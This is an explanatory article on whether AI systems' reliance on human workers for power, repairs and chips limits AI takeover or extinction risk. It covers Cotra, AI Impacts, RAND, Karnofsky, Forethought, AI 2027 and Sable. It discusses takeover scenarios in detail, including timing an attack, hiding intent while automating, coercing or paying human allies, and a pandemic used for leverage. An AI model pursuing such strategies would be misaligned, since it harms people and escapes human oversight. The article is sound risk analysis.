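# AI's dependence on human workers for power, repairs and chips

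## What AI systems need human workers for

An AI system is software that a computer can copy in seconds, but it runs on machines that take far longer to make. People build, power and repair these machines, and eventually replace them. An AI system that came to act against human wishes would still need someone or something to do this work. Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI disagree about how much protection this gives.

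The *AI production stack* is everything AI needs to keep running and growing. It includes data centers, power supply, chip factories, mines and transport, along with the people and machines that work in them. Its extent is easiest to see by tracing supplies backwards from a model that is answering a question.

### From the server to the mine

AI models run on *accelerators*, chips that do their heavy computation. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs). Google designs its own kind, the tensor processing unit. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a reference list from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes it as a chip mainly for the mathematics of AI, especially operations on large matrices (grids of numbers). Accelerators sit in servers mounted in racks, and parts of this equipment fail. Monitoring software can report a fault remotely, but someone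 has to be in the building to replace the part. OpenAI's *Datacenter Hardware Operations Technician Lead, Industrial Compute* is an advertisement for a senior technician to work on site in Abilene, Texas, five days a week. The job includes diagnosing faults in servers and GPUs, tracing recurring faults to their cause and helping to plan the stock of spare parts.

A data center has to bring in electricity and carry away heat, and AI has made both harder. By 2027, a single rack the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, and the cooling system would have to remove as much heat from it as 30 gas boilers produce. The load can also swing by more than half of the servers' rated capacity within a second, which is one reason operators install batteries.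 *The Heartbeat of the Digital World Runs on People* (2026), from Equinix, which runs data centers around the world, describes the specialists in electrical systems, cooling and networks who staff its sites day and night all year. More than half of the respondents to Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (2026) reported difficulty finding qualified candidates for open jobs.

Most data center companies prefer to take electricity from the grid, which needs workers to run it. Power plant operators work in control rooms, where they start and stop generators and turbines and adjust the flow of power. Dispatchers route current around lines that need maintenance and respond when a transformer or transmission line fails, since one failure can cause cascading outages across the network. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Power Plant Operators, Distributors, and Dispatchers*,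 these workers train on site for several years and work rotating shifts of eight or twelve hours. The bureau expects automation to take over some tasks, such as rerouting power during an outage, but projects only a 4 percent fall in US employment in these occupations between 2025 and 2035.

Some American developers are building gas-fired plants next to their data centers rather than waiting for a grid connection. The IEA calculates that a reliable supply of this kind takes 30 to 70 percent more equipment than the demand alone would require. A private plant doesn't need a grid dispatcher, but it still needs mechanics to maintain the turbines and crews to work the gas wells and pipelines.

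All of these people keep existing hardware running. New hardware starts in a *fab*, a factory that makes computer chips. A chip designer such as Nvidia sends the fab files that describe the chip's physical layout, according to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's primer *How AI Chips Are Made*. The fab then builds the chip on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon usually 300 millimeters across. Fabs are among the most automated factories in the world, but they still employ production technicians. Texas A&M University–Central Texas' *Military Talent Pipeline* describes the technicians' main task to job seekers as keeping the automated line running around the clock.

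The fab's machines also need people to maintain them. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips. The most advanced type produces its light by firing lasers at droplets of tin 60,000 times a second. ASML's *Our business strategy* describes the working day of a support engineer in Chandler, Arizona. He or she starts at seven by reading the night team's notes on faults from the past twelve hours. If a machine is down, colleagues work on it in the fab while the engineer studies its data remotely. ASML already uses AI to predict failures and help with diagnosis, but it reports that its newer and more complex machines still depend heavily on human expertise. The machines also depend on workers at ASML's suppliers, which provide about 80 percent of its materials and parts.

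The supply chain for chips begins at mines. One of the best-known mining sites is around Spruce Pine, North Carolina, where miners dig out a rock called pegmatite. Two companies crush, wash and sort the rock, then purify it further with chemicals and heat to produce very pure quartz. Goodin (2026) reports in the US Geological Survey's *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)* that manufacturers turn this quartz into crucibles, the vessels they need for making the silicon ingots that they later process into wafers. High-purity quartz has no economic substitute for most of its uses.

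### Self-sufficient AI

The most widely discussed account of what AI would need to do without human workers is Ajeya Cotra's essay *Self-sufficient AI*, published on January 5, 2026. Cotra works at METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. She defines a *self-sufficient AI* population as a set of AI systems with enough physical infrastructure that, if every human suddenly died, they could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely. The infrastructure includes the chips, the industry that produces and powers them, and robots able to build and maintain that industry.

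Cotra proposes this milestone as a replacement for "artificial general intelligence", or AGI. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and Wikipedia defines it as AI that would match or surpass people across virtually all cognitive tasks. Cotra objects that readers take phrases like "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" to mean very different things. The commentator Dean Ball had recently claimed that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, was more or less AGI already. Cotra disagreed, but she did not find the dispute very interesting, because the term is loose enough for either side to keep its position. Her milestone is much less vague, because it depends on whether the machines would still be running and multiplying some years after a plague had killed everyone. People who agree that AGI has arrived can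 still differ by decades on when AI will reach that milestone.

She also has a professional reason. She studies whether AI systems could take over the world, and a misaligned AI (one with goals its developers did not intend) would be trying to reduce its dependence on people. By considering how it would become self-sufficient, observers could identify steps to watch for.

The definition depends on deployment as well as ability. An AI that could run every part of the stack if someone gave it the robots would not count as self-sufficient while people still built and maintained the power plants. If everyone died, it might have to build and deploy robots before the grid failed. Cotra regards this as an advantage of the definition. She expects the gap between ability and deployment to be short, because AI companies, fabs and equipment makers would automate their own operations as soon as the technology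 allowed, since that would be faster and cheaper. Someone who expects a long gap disagrees with her about the future, and that disagreement would not show under a definition based on ability alone.

The milestone also requires two kinds of work. First, the AIs would have to keep themselves running by repairing and eventually replacing power equipment, buildings and chips as they decay. Second, they would have to make more hardware. They could multiply without it for a while by making their software more efficient and fitting more copies onto the chips they had, but those gains would run out. Further growth would then require mines, wafers, lithography machines, new buildings and new power stations, and over longer periods new materials and energy sources as the old ones became scarce. An AI that could make the repairs but not run a chip factory would survive for some time but would not meet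 the definition.

Cotra expects the approach to self-sufficiency to be blurry. For years, robots may do most of the work while people do odd tasks, and nobody may be sure how replaceable those people are. So she also proposes weaker milestones. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss how many people a given population of AIs would need, and whether those people would have to be experts or could just follow an AI's instructions. Lee's answer depends partly on geography, because a robot may do 99 percent of a job and still need a person for the rest, and if the job is at a mine in Chile, the person has to be at that mine. They disagree widely about when full self-sufficiency might come, but they agree that AIs would be running the work, with people doing the physical tasks, well before then. Cotra would like someone to map the whole stack,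 job by job, and track how the number of indispensable people changes.

A later essay in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, defines three thresholds for measuring this dependence. A sector reaches *adequacy* when its machines could produce anything at all with every human gone. It reaches *parity* when removing the AIs would slow it more than removing the humans, and *supremacy* when output would rise if the humans left. Farming has not reached adequacy, because tractors and harvesters raise yields enormously but would stand still without people. Machines can multiply what workers produce many times over and still need some of them to produce anything, so high automation in a fab or a power plant is weak evidence that it could run without people.

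### Extinction, takeover and leverage

Writers draw on AI's need for people to answer three questions, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

Cotra's milestone best fits the question of whether an AI could exterminate people and survive. AIs would have to be self-sufficient before the last person died, or they would cause their own end too. This constrains only an AI whose goals include or require its continued existence.

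*Takeover* means that AI systems gain lasting control over the world against human wishes, whether or not people survive. AI systems would not have to be self-sufficient to do this, just as governments have always ruled farmers while depending on them. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could hold firm control while relying on humans for key physical tasks, and that they could manipulate or coerce some people into building the infrastructure that would later make people unnecessary. She therefore warns against waiting for self-sufficient AI before putting safeguards in place.

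Whether people can get anything in return for their work depends on their *leverage*, the power to obtain concessions by credibly threatening to withhold something the other side needs. A threat to stop work is credible when workers can act together and bear the consequences of stopping. Being needed is not enough. Plantation owners could not have brought in a harvest without the people they enslaved, but those people had very little power to bargain.

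An AI that depends on human workers might be unable to kill everyone without destroying itself. It might still be able to rule them, and be under no pressure to offer them anything.

### Running time and replacement time

Two lengths of time matter to all three questions. *Running time* is how long AI hardware keeps working after its human workers stop. *Replacement time* is how long an AI would need to get the same work done without them. An AI can keep running without its workers only if its replacement time is shorter than its running time.

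In an example with invented numbers, a data center and its power plant could run untended for three weeks, but the AI would need nine weeks to get working robots into the plant, so the power would fail six weeks too early. If the robots were already on site and had practiced the job, replacing the workers might take two days, and three weeks would be more than enough. A self-sufficient AI is the extreme case, in which replacements for human workers are in place across the whole stack before any of them stop working.

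Each step of the stack has its own pair of numbers. Among the steps that keep existing hardware on, the shortest running time sets the deadline, because a working server is useless once its cooling stops. Losing fabs and mines would take longer to have an effect. If every fab closed tomorrow, the chips already in use would keep running, and the AI would have until too few of them still worked. It could also extend its running time by shutting down some hardware to save fuel and spare parts, but it would then have less computing power to organize the replacement.

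Who or what could replace the workers depends on the scenario. After an extinction, only machines can do the work. An AI in control of a living population could also pay, persuade or force other people to do it. In a strike, the workers have to hold out for longer than it takes to replace them, and they need electricity too. The test is also less decisive for a strike, because an employer that could outlast it will sometimes settle to avoid the cost.

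An earlier essay, *You are Underestimating The Likelihood That Convergent Instrumental Subgoals Lead to Aligned AGI*, proposed something close to half of this test. It suggested asking whether any fully automated data center exists that does not rely on a working global supply chain, and using how often data centers, long-range optical networks and power plants need human intervention as a proxy for the risk an AI would run by disrupting the economy. That frequency helps estimate running time, but it has to be compared with replacement time, because an AI with a capable robot on site could maintain even a plant that needs attention every week.

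People have drawn four different conclusions from this dependence. AI Impacts, a research group, holds that an AI that killed everyone would probably doom itself, because it would destroy the system that sustains it. Others think an AI could take control without robots by directing the people it needs. A third view is that an AI could manage with a few robots and salvaged parts, and slowly rebuild the rest. The most hopeful view is that people and AI could bargain because they need each other. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* argues from game theory and evolutionary biology that even a misaligned AI would be unlikely to subjugate or eradicate people and might well cooperate with them.

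## The view that AI cannot afford to lose its human workers

The idea that machines would need people is much older than modern AI. *Wanted*, an online appeal for examples of the idea, includes one from 1863, when the English writer Samuel Butler argued that machines would need humans to help them reproduce. In an interview with one contributor, the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave two further reasons for machines to keep people alive: dependencies are very hard to remove completely, and people are a kind of backup, since they would eventually build new machines if the existing ones disappeared.

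This argument began as a reply to a much grimmer prediction. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* that losing a conflict with a powerful enough AI would look at least as deadly as if everybody on Earth "suddenly falls over dead within the same second". *AGI Ruin* lists his reasons for expecting advanced AI to kill everyone unless researchers solve problems they are not on course to solve.

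In 2023 a blog post from AI Impacts answered that both sides can lose a conflict. If everyone in something like today's society dropped dead, nobody would remain to run the power plants or make replacement parts, and the AI would probably be doomed as well. The post calls this a potential murder-suicide. Its argument has four premises:

1. An AI with long-term goals has to survive, because it must be around to pursue them.
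2. To survive, it needs the AI production stack.
3. The stack needs people, who do essential work at many of its stages.
4. An AI that has never done this work can't be sure that it could do all of it, so killing the workers would gamble its future on untested skills.

It follows that an AI with long-term goals would not kill everyone until it had shown that it could maintain the stack itself.

This view depends mostly on the claim that relying on untested skills is a gamble. AI's current dependence on human workers is hard to dispute, but an AI could accept it and still kill them all if it were confident that robots could take over their work the next morning.

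### Why the gamble looks bad

AI Impacts gives good reasons to doubt such confidence. The supply chain for advanced chips is one of the most complicated ever created, with a few key companies at each step and the steps scattered around the world. Much of the know-how is in engineers' heads, and other organizations have found it difficult to copy, even with people to do the physical work. An AI that had killed everyone would have to copy it without any human help.

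Yudkowsky's own reasoning can strengthen the point. He argues in MIRI's list that people must align a dangerously capable AI on the first critical try, because failure would leave nobody to try again. He thinks they would eventually succeed if they had unlimited retries. An AI that killed its maintainers would likewise have to manage without them on its first critical try. It might have practiced each job beforehand, but it could not have rehearsed losing every supplier, grid dispatcher and truck driver on the same day.

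Waiting would also seem a minor sacrifice to an AI that cares about the very long run. If it expects to pursue its goals for millions of years, a decade spent learning to maintain a power grid is a short delay in exchange for better odds.

Waiting would put the AI at risk as well as delay it. *But why would the AI kill us?* points out that people who have built one superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) could build another, which might be a real threat to the first. People might also discover what the AI intended and shut it down. Attacking early would be risky too, so the AI would have to compare the two options.

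Suppose that an AI that killed everyone today would have a 60 percent chance of keeping the stack going, and that five years of preparation would raise this to 95 percent. If there is a 10 percent risk that people will stop it or build a successful rival during those years, its chance of success after waiting is 0.90 × 0.95, or about 86 percent, so it should wait. If that risk is 40 percent, its chance after waiting is 57 percent, so it should attack now. The break-even risk is about 37 percent.

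These numbers are invented, but they show that the argument leaves out the risk of waiting. AI Impacts describes killing everyone without a guarantee of self-maintenance as an unacceptable risk. For an AI that expected people to discover it within the year, it might be the best option available. The argument is strongest while robots can do little of the work. An early attack then has almost no chance of leaving the AI with the power, repairs and chips it needs, so waiting is better even if the AI is unlikely to get through it. The argument weakens as robots improve, even if they are still far from replacing every worker.

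AI Impacts (2023) summarized the post more cautiously in its newsletter. It wrote that AI systems currently rely too much on infrastructure that people support to easily cause human extinction without putting themselves at risk. This wording leaves open that AI systems could become less reliant on people, or could avoid the danger with difficulty, and it describes that danger as a risk rather than a certainty.

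### Could an AI do the work without practice?

The post considers four objections to its own argument. The most direct is that a very capable AI could work out how to run everything. AI Impacts accepts that it might, but says the AI could be confident of this only after practical tests. Robots with hands as good as human ones would greatly reduce the danger to the AI but not remove it, because most people have such hands and still find it hard to learn a skilled trade.

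Yudkowsky expects advanced AI to need much less practice than people do. His example in MIRI's list is AlphaZero, a program that surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. A computer can reproduce the rules of Go exactly, so AlphaZero practiced on the real game. A simulated chip factory, however, is only as accurate as its designers' knowledge of real ones, and much of that knowledge is unwritten. The example is good evidence that AI can learn very fast where practice is accurate and takes few resources, but much weaker evidence about jobs where each attempt uses up materials and time.

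An AI might not have to get everything right immediately, though. Cotra and Lee discuss whether a future AI could handle an unfamiliar task by searching textbooks, doing the job badly at first and improving by trial and error. Cotra thinks AI systems will be much better at this within ten years. Whether that would be good enough depends on how long each part of the stack can keep running. A serious mistake at a power plant could stop the AI within hours, but AI Impacts puts the lifetime of a GPU at about five to seven years, which would leave time for many failed attempts to make new ones. A commenter on *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, a forum copy of the post, suggests that an AI with enough automated industry might have years to learn how to repair and expand it.

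An AI would therefore have to test fewer skills before an attack than it would eventually need. It would still have to be sure of the ones it tested, and have good reason to expect that it could learn the rest in time.

Another commenter there objects that the post misreads Yudkowsky, arguing that an AI able to kill everyone in an instant would already have been able to secure its independence, and would have known that it had to. Yudkowsky's text supports this reading. Just before the line about everyone falling over dead, he says that a powerful enough AI would not find it difficult to reach "overpowering capabilities independent of human infrastructure".

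On this reading, Yudkowsky and AI Impacts agree that the AI would become independent before it attacked. They disagree about how hard the preparation would be and whether anyone would see it. Yudkowsky has in mind an entirely new technology that could reproduce itself without mines or factories, so the AI would not need the present stack or the people who run it. Cotra and Lee also disagree about this possibility. Cotra finds it hard to give it a very low probability, while Lee suspects that the technology would take decades to develop. If Lee is right, an AI in a hurry would have to learn to run ordinary industry, where people can watch it.

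### Practicing where people can see

If untested skills are the problem, an AI could test them before it attacked. AI Impacts replies that people could detect this much more easily than a lie about the AI's goals. An AI's goals may have no outward sign until it acts on them. A chip factory is a large building full of specialized machines, and only a few companies sell the most important ones. Investigators could discover that an AI was running such a factory, or its own electric grid, without understanding anything about its mind. The post adds that people might order the test themselves by asking an AI to prove that it can rebuild itself from scratch, which it calls an obviously dangerous request.

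The protection fails if people see the practice but think it is normal. Companies already want AI to do this work. Cotra expects developers to train AI systems on the know-how of Taiwanese fab workers because automating those jobs would make money. An AI that wanted to stop depending on human workers could let its owners buy the robots, arrange the training and correct its mistakes, and would only have to hide why it wanted the job.

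It is less clear how far the profit motive would drive automation. Lee suspects that fabs have already automated most of their routine tasks, so replacing the remaining staff would save wages without making a factory much faster. Cotra answers that AI companies want more chips than the industry can make, and that the larger gain would come from building more fabs. Clara Collier, who chaired their conversation, raises the harder case of suppliers further up the chain. They make thousands of parts and materials that the stack also relies on, and may have little to gain from automation.

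In those neglected jobs, an AI might have to arrange its own practice, and people would more easily notice that its activity was strange. Cotra answers that general-purpose robots would eventually do many such jobs without being developed separately for each one. If so, an AI could learn most of what it needed in factories that pay for automation and apply it in those that don't.

A full rehearsal of running without human workers would still be hard to explain. A mining company may want a mine without miners, and a utility may want a power plant without operators, but neither has a commercial reason to test whether the whole system could run without people. An AI could instead test each part under a different owner, but it would have to accept some risk that parts that worked separately would fail together.

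Visibility helps only if people know what to look for. A new robot in a fab would alarm nobody. Cotra would like someone to keep a record of how many indispensable workers remain across the stack, which could show a dangerous trend even if every step in it was ordinary business.

### Keeping the workers, or not caring

An AI could also enslave or persuade the people with the right skills until it had learned to replace them. AI Impacts agrees that this is possible, but considers it much harder than winning over a small, selected group, because it would require the cooperation of all the relevant people, who live all over the world and may have very different loyalties. Whether an AI could control so many workers is a separate and large question, but anyone who raises this objection has already accepted that humans would not all die at once. One commenter on *A TAI which kills all humans might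 also doom itself* expects an AI that wanted to expand into space to keep some people around, possibly for several human generations, because that would be the fastest way to become self-sufficient and would take the fewest resources.

The remaining objection is that an AI might not care whether it survived. AI Impacts answers that the scenario it criticizes already assumes long-term goals. Researchers expect such goals to make an AI seek resources and control, which are useful for almost any long-term purpose. They call this tendency *instrumental convergence*. An AI without long-term goals would have less reason to preserve itself, but also less reason to kill everyone.

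This is a fair answer to Yudkowsky, but real dangers remain. The post notes that some humans kill others and then themselves. A person might deliberately give an AI a destructive goal, or the AI might fail to think ahead. A commenter on the forum copy compares this last possibility to a nuclear meltdown rather than a nuclear war. The commenter imagines a successor to ChaosGPT, an AI agent from 2023 whose creator had told it to destroy humanity. The successor seizes computing power and communications because it is playing the part of an evil AI. It causes a catastrophe, and when it later needs maintenance, nobody is there to provide it.

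An AI that doesn't care about its future could kill the people it depends on. It would then shut down, as the argument predicts, but too late to save them. The same is true of an AI that cares about its future but overestimates its ability to run power plants. Dependence deters an AI only if it recognizes that dependence and judges its own abilities fairly well.

### RAND's four conditions

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organization, came to the subject of human maintenance by studying whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the 2025 study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread.

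The team then tried to disprove the hypothesis. It asked whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would want to, and counted only complete extinction as success. It worked through scenarios involving nuclear war, pathogens and changes to the climate, and found that extinction would be very hard to cause but could not be completely ruled out.

Vermeer lists four things the AI would need: extinction as an objective, control of the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its actions for long enough to succeed, and the ability to carry on without humans to support it. The team concluded that an AI lacking any one of these would fail. Vermeer adds that someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps without intending to.

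According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the full study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, describes a pandemic that kills so many people that the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down". Some communities would have isolated themselves and survived, so the AI would still have to kill them to cause extinction.

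The AI Impacts post gives a different reason for an AI to need maintenance, which applies only if the AI cares about its long-term future. RAND's condition applies even to an AI that is willing to die, provided that it wants every human dead, because it must keep working until it has killed the last survivors. The condition is also easier to meet, because this AI's hardware would only have to outlast the remaining people, whereas a self-sufficient AI would have to replace its chips indefinitely. The hardware might have to last for years, but the AI might not need a chip industry.

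The team examined three known threats, so it could show how difficult those were but not that a more capable AI would find nothing else. The requirement to function without people would apply beyond these scenarios, to any method of extinction that took longer than the AI could keep running.

### Control before extinction

The Existential Risk Observatory, an organization that works on threats to human survival, criticized the RAND study for this narrow choice of threats. Its larger complaint was that the team had given the AI an unnecessarily hard task. Those who take power seldom do it by killing everyone in the territory they want. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01 percent of the country's population of nine million. An AI that had gained control in a similar way could later bring about extinction by any means and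 over any length of time.

Under this reply, the fourth condition still applies but no longer has a deadline, because an AI in control could have people build the machines that would replace them, as Cotra also thinks. The Dutch example shows that forcing a surrender can take little killing. It is weaker evidence that an AI could then get years of skilled work from the people who surrendered.

A commenter under the AI Impacts post makes a different criticism. The commenter agrees that an AI seeking power would need the Earth to remain fit for humans for more than zero days, and thinks the interesting question is how many. The commenter argues that the post can't settle this because its author never tried to solve the problem as the AI would, and so missed "obvious partial mitigations" and overstated the difficulties. An AI could look for ways to manage with less than the whole present stack,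 using fewer parts, skills or people, and each one it found would shorten the time it depended on humans.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further and argue that AI would stop needing people altogether. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that people are almost never the most efficient way for a superintelligence to achieve a goal. A human working with an AI plays chess better than a human alone but worse than the AI alone. Doctors who use AI to help with a diagnosis often do worse than the AI alone. A companion page, *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?*, compares people to horses, which lost most of their uses as technology advanced.

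The chess and medical examples are about thinking, while AI Impacts' argument is mainly about work that someone has to do on site. A superintelligence might design a far better maintenance worker than any human, but it would still need humans until it had built enough of these workers. Horses likewise kept pulling carts while factories built the first trucks. The comparison with horses suggests that people would eventually become dispensable, which AI Impacts does not deny, but it gives little indication of how long that would take.

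If the argument is sound, an AI with long-term goals has a reason to put off killing everyone until it can do without them. People might use that time to discover its intentions or build better safeguards. But as a contributor to *Wanted* remarked, an AI needing humans is not the same as a good outcome. Needing workers gives the AI no reason to leave people in charge, and it may give the AI a reason to take over. Workers could walk out or switch off the power, and controlling them would reduce that danger.

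## The view that AI could direct the workers it needs

Rulers and employers have always depended on the people they command, and an AI might too. If it couldn't repair a power plant, it could control the people who can and have them keep the plant running until it had machines to replace them.

Ajeya Cotra takes this possibility seriously, and adds in Planned Obsolescence that people might secretly build some of the infrastructure the AI needs. Even if AI Impacts is right that an AI couldn't yet kill everyone and keep running, it could still take over. Anyone who holds this view has to explain how software without a body would come to give orders, and why so many people would keep following them.

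### How an AI without a body could gain allies

Holden Karnofsky discussed the beginning of this process in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog, Cold Takes. He argues that AI could be dangerous even if it could do only what a person can do working remotely from a computer, because there would be so many copies of it. Other writers had imagined an AI far more intelligent than any human.

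Karnofsky estimates the number of AI copies by supposing that training the AI takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ per second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running 300 million copies for a year each. By comparison, the world has about five billion people of working age. Karnofsky adapted his figures from an earlier report by Cotra that had very wide error bars, so the true number could easily be ten times larger or smaller.

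At first, people could defeat these AIs by switching off their servers. Cold Takes describes the AIs seeking an "AI headquarters", a property where nobody would do that. They could recruit people to rent or buy it by paying them, deceiving them, threatening them, or honestly promising to treat them better once AIs were in charge. The property would officially belong to these human allies, so outsiders, including the authorities, might see only a group of people renting servers to trade on financial markets. As the headquarters gained money, weapons and supporters, governments might hesitate to attack it, just as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

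Karnofsky leaves aside why AIs would want to do this and assumes that they would cooperate with one another. His argument shows that an AI without a body could still hire people to do physical work. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes a real case that supports part of this argument. A language model with its own account on the social network X asked its audience for money to hire a server, and donations eventually left it with more than $50 million in cryptocurrency. People will evidently give money to an AI, but donating is much easier than working for an AI for years.

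The headquarters would depend on the rest of the economy, including a power plant for electricity and a fab for replacement chips. The workers there could keep working for their usual employers without becoming the AI's allies, and the AI would be one more customer. It would need loyal people only for a few sensitive jobs and could buy everything else.

An AI could also use threats to direct workers without threatening most of them. Cold Takes suggests that AIs might threaten political leaders or the chief executives of AI companies to make them cooperate. An AI that controlled the head of an electricity company wouldn't have to threaten the company's mechanics, who would still get their instructions from the same managers.

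All this is easiest for an AI that stays hidden. Once it ruled openly, suppliers would know they were selling to an AI, and it would need another way to keep them working.

### Cameras and earpieces

An AI in power might also lack the right workers. Experts could die, resign or refuse to help, and training new ones takes years. *AI-directed labor*, in which people do physical work by following an AI's step-by-step instructions, could reduce this problem. For example, a worker wears a camera and an earpiece so that the AI can see the machine, tell the worker which bolt to loosen, and check the result before giving the next instruction. The AI supplies the expertise but relies on the worker for the hands, balance and sense of touch that robots still lack.

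In their conversation, Cotra asked Timothy B. Lee whether an AI population could depend on a thousand unskilled people directed in this way long before it could do without people. Lee thought a thousand was far too few, but he accepted the idea. He could imagine a society in which an AI made all the high-level decisions and people with cameras and earpieces did exactly as it told them. He thought this could be possible "a decade or longer" before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost.

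This is a large concession, because Lee is very skeptical about robots. He doubts that they will soon have hands as good as ours, and he expects them to need frequent and expensive repairs. Cotra and Lee agree that human bodies have neither problem and can work for decades in all sorts of conditions. So Lee's reasons for expecting robots to arrive late are also reasons to expect a long period in which an AI could run things by directing people. Agreeing with him about robots is a reason to worry less about extinction in the near future, but not to worry less about takeover.

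Lee's main reservation is that the people would have to be willing. He said that they wouldn't put up with a whole society run by an AI that dictates their every action, then corrected himself and said he hoped they wouldn't.

Daniel Kokotajlo, founder of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, said in a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez that he expects a superintelligence expanding into the physical world would at first pay millions of people to build things for it. It could hire people who knew nothing about construction, watch through their phones and tell them where each part goes. He calls such a worker a "moist robot". Many people already take detailed instructions from a boss for eight hours a day, and might do so for an AI if the pay were good.

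An AI that directs novices through earpieces can pass on only what it knows. If only the engineers who look after a fab machine know the settings that keep it working, the AI would have to keep those engineers, at least until it had watched them do the work. Some skills also take practice: a novice can replace a failed server by following instructions, but may need months to learn to weld reliably, however good the advice.

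### Forethought's tenfold estimate

Direction by AI might also make people far more productive. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by the research organization Forethought, estimates that such direction could raise the world's physical output about tenfold. The paper treats AI-directed labor as the first stage of a very rapid industrial expansion, before robots run the factories. This stage could start earlier because it requires better AI but not better robots. Forethought presents the work as a rough research note and is not very confident in its methods or conclusions.

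The estimate multiplies three gains. Workers would become about twice as productive, organizations about three times as productive, and the number of manual workers would roughly double. Forethought rounds the product, twelve, to ten.

The figure for workers comes from studies of how output varies within a firm, in which the very best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. To double output, AI would have to raise the average worker to the top of this range. Coaching could give everyone the best worker's knowledge, but some of the difference presumably comes from strength, dexterity and effort. However, Forethought notes that AI might find methods better than any worker uses today.

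The factor of three for organizations is based on a similar comparison between firms. In the studies that Forethought uses, firms well above the average are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average firm. AI could copy their planning quickly, but Forethought accepts that improving their physical equipment would take longer. If the best firms are productive partly because they hire the best workers, the estimate also counts that advantage twice.

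The doubling of the manual workforce has the least evidence behind it. Forethought expects many people to move into physical work once AI can do their office jobs, and says this could easily double output. AI coaching would help them start, but they would also need tools, materials and somewhere to work. Doubling the number of workers on a building site would not double the speed of construction if they all had to share one crane.

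Small changes to these numbers make a big difference to the result because they are multiplied together. If workers become 1.5 times as productive, organizations improve by a factor of 1.7, and the larger workforce raises output by another 50%, total output rises less than fourfold. That would still be a very large gain, but the tenfold figure is closer to an optimistic guess than a central estimate.

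Forethought also describes an economy in which people want to follow the AI's advice. Workers who resented the AI could do the minimum, ignore good suggestions or damage the machines, and much of the gain would disappear. This gives an AI a reason to prefer pay and persuasion to force, at least while it needs careful work.

If workers did cooperate, the AI would need them for less time. With even a fourfold increase in output, they could build many more robots, and factories to make still more. Individual workers would also become somewhat less important. Forethought suggests that wages for manual work might rise, but that pay might become more equal because AI direction would make workers easier to substitute for one another. A power company could replace a worker who relies on AI instructions through an earpiece more easily than it can replace an experienced turbine mechanic today.

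### Two stories about the period of dependence

Two well-known scenarios describe how an AI might use people while it still needs them. In one it pays them, and in the other it makes them ill and controls the cure.

AI 2027, which Kokotajlo's group published in 2025, is a fictional forecast with two endings. In the ending where the United States and China keep racing, an AI called Agent-5 gains the trust of its developer and the American government by being extremely useful. By late 2027 it could attempt a coup, but people could probably still switch it off, so it prefers to gain influence through existing institutions. AI 2027 says the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

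In 2028 both countries set up special economic zones, where AI plans production and the usual regulations don't apply. People who have lost their jobs to AI move there for very high salaries. Agent-5 manages them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses, telling them in detail how to build factories they could not have designed themselves. By the end of the year the zones make a million robots a month. In 2029 a joint successor, Consensus-1, replaces Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart and inherits their aims. People realize they are obsolete, and in mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills them.

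AI 2027 is persuasive about how an AI could recruit workers. In the story, Agent-5 doesn't have to force anyone into a factory. AI has already taken many people's jobs, the new factory jobs pay well, and the governments think they are winning an arms race. AI 2027 is less convincing as independent support for Forethought's view of how fast industry could grow, because it refers readers to Forethought's work and basically agrees with it.

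According to Rodriguez, Kokotajlo's median forecast for superintelligence was 2027 when the scenario came out and 2029 by the time of the interview. He had a new forecasting model, and he also cited an experiment in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with the AI tools of the time but believed they were faster. He still expected an AI to use the human economy first and switch to robots later.

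Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* features an AI called Sable. According to SuperSummary's study guide, Sable escapes from its developer and gathers money and helpers, many of whom don't know what they are helping. It then begins to fear that people will build a rival AI. It wants to weaken human control without losing the infrastructure it still needs, so it looks for a disease that would let it choose whom to save.

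The resulting pandemic causes cancers that doctors can treat only with cures designed by a version of Sable. People devote every GPU in the world to running it. A tenth of the population dies within six months, and the shortage of workers ends all resistance to automation. Factories start making humanoid robots to replace the dead. In SuperSummary's account, a shrinking human population looks after the infrastructure alongside these robots until Sable becomes superintelligent and invents technology that needs neither people nor robots.

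Sable depends on its workers, but they depend on it even more. An electrician who stopped maintaining a data center might be shutting down the computers designing their own treatment. Sable also takes a greater risk than Consensus-1 because it starts killing people before the robot factories are ready, whereas Consensus-1 waits until robots have taken over the work. Sable's plan fails if workers in any essential job die faster than it can replace them. It could reduce this risk by choosing whom to save, but it would have to know which workers were essential, including those at obscure suppliers.

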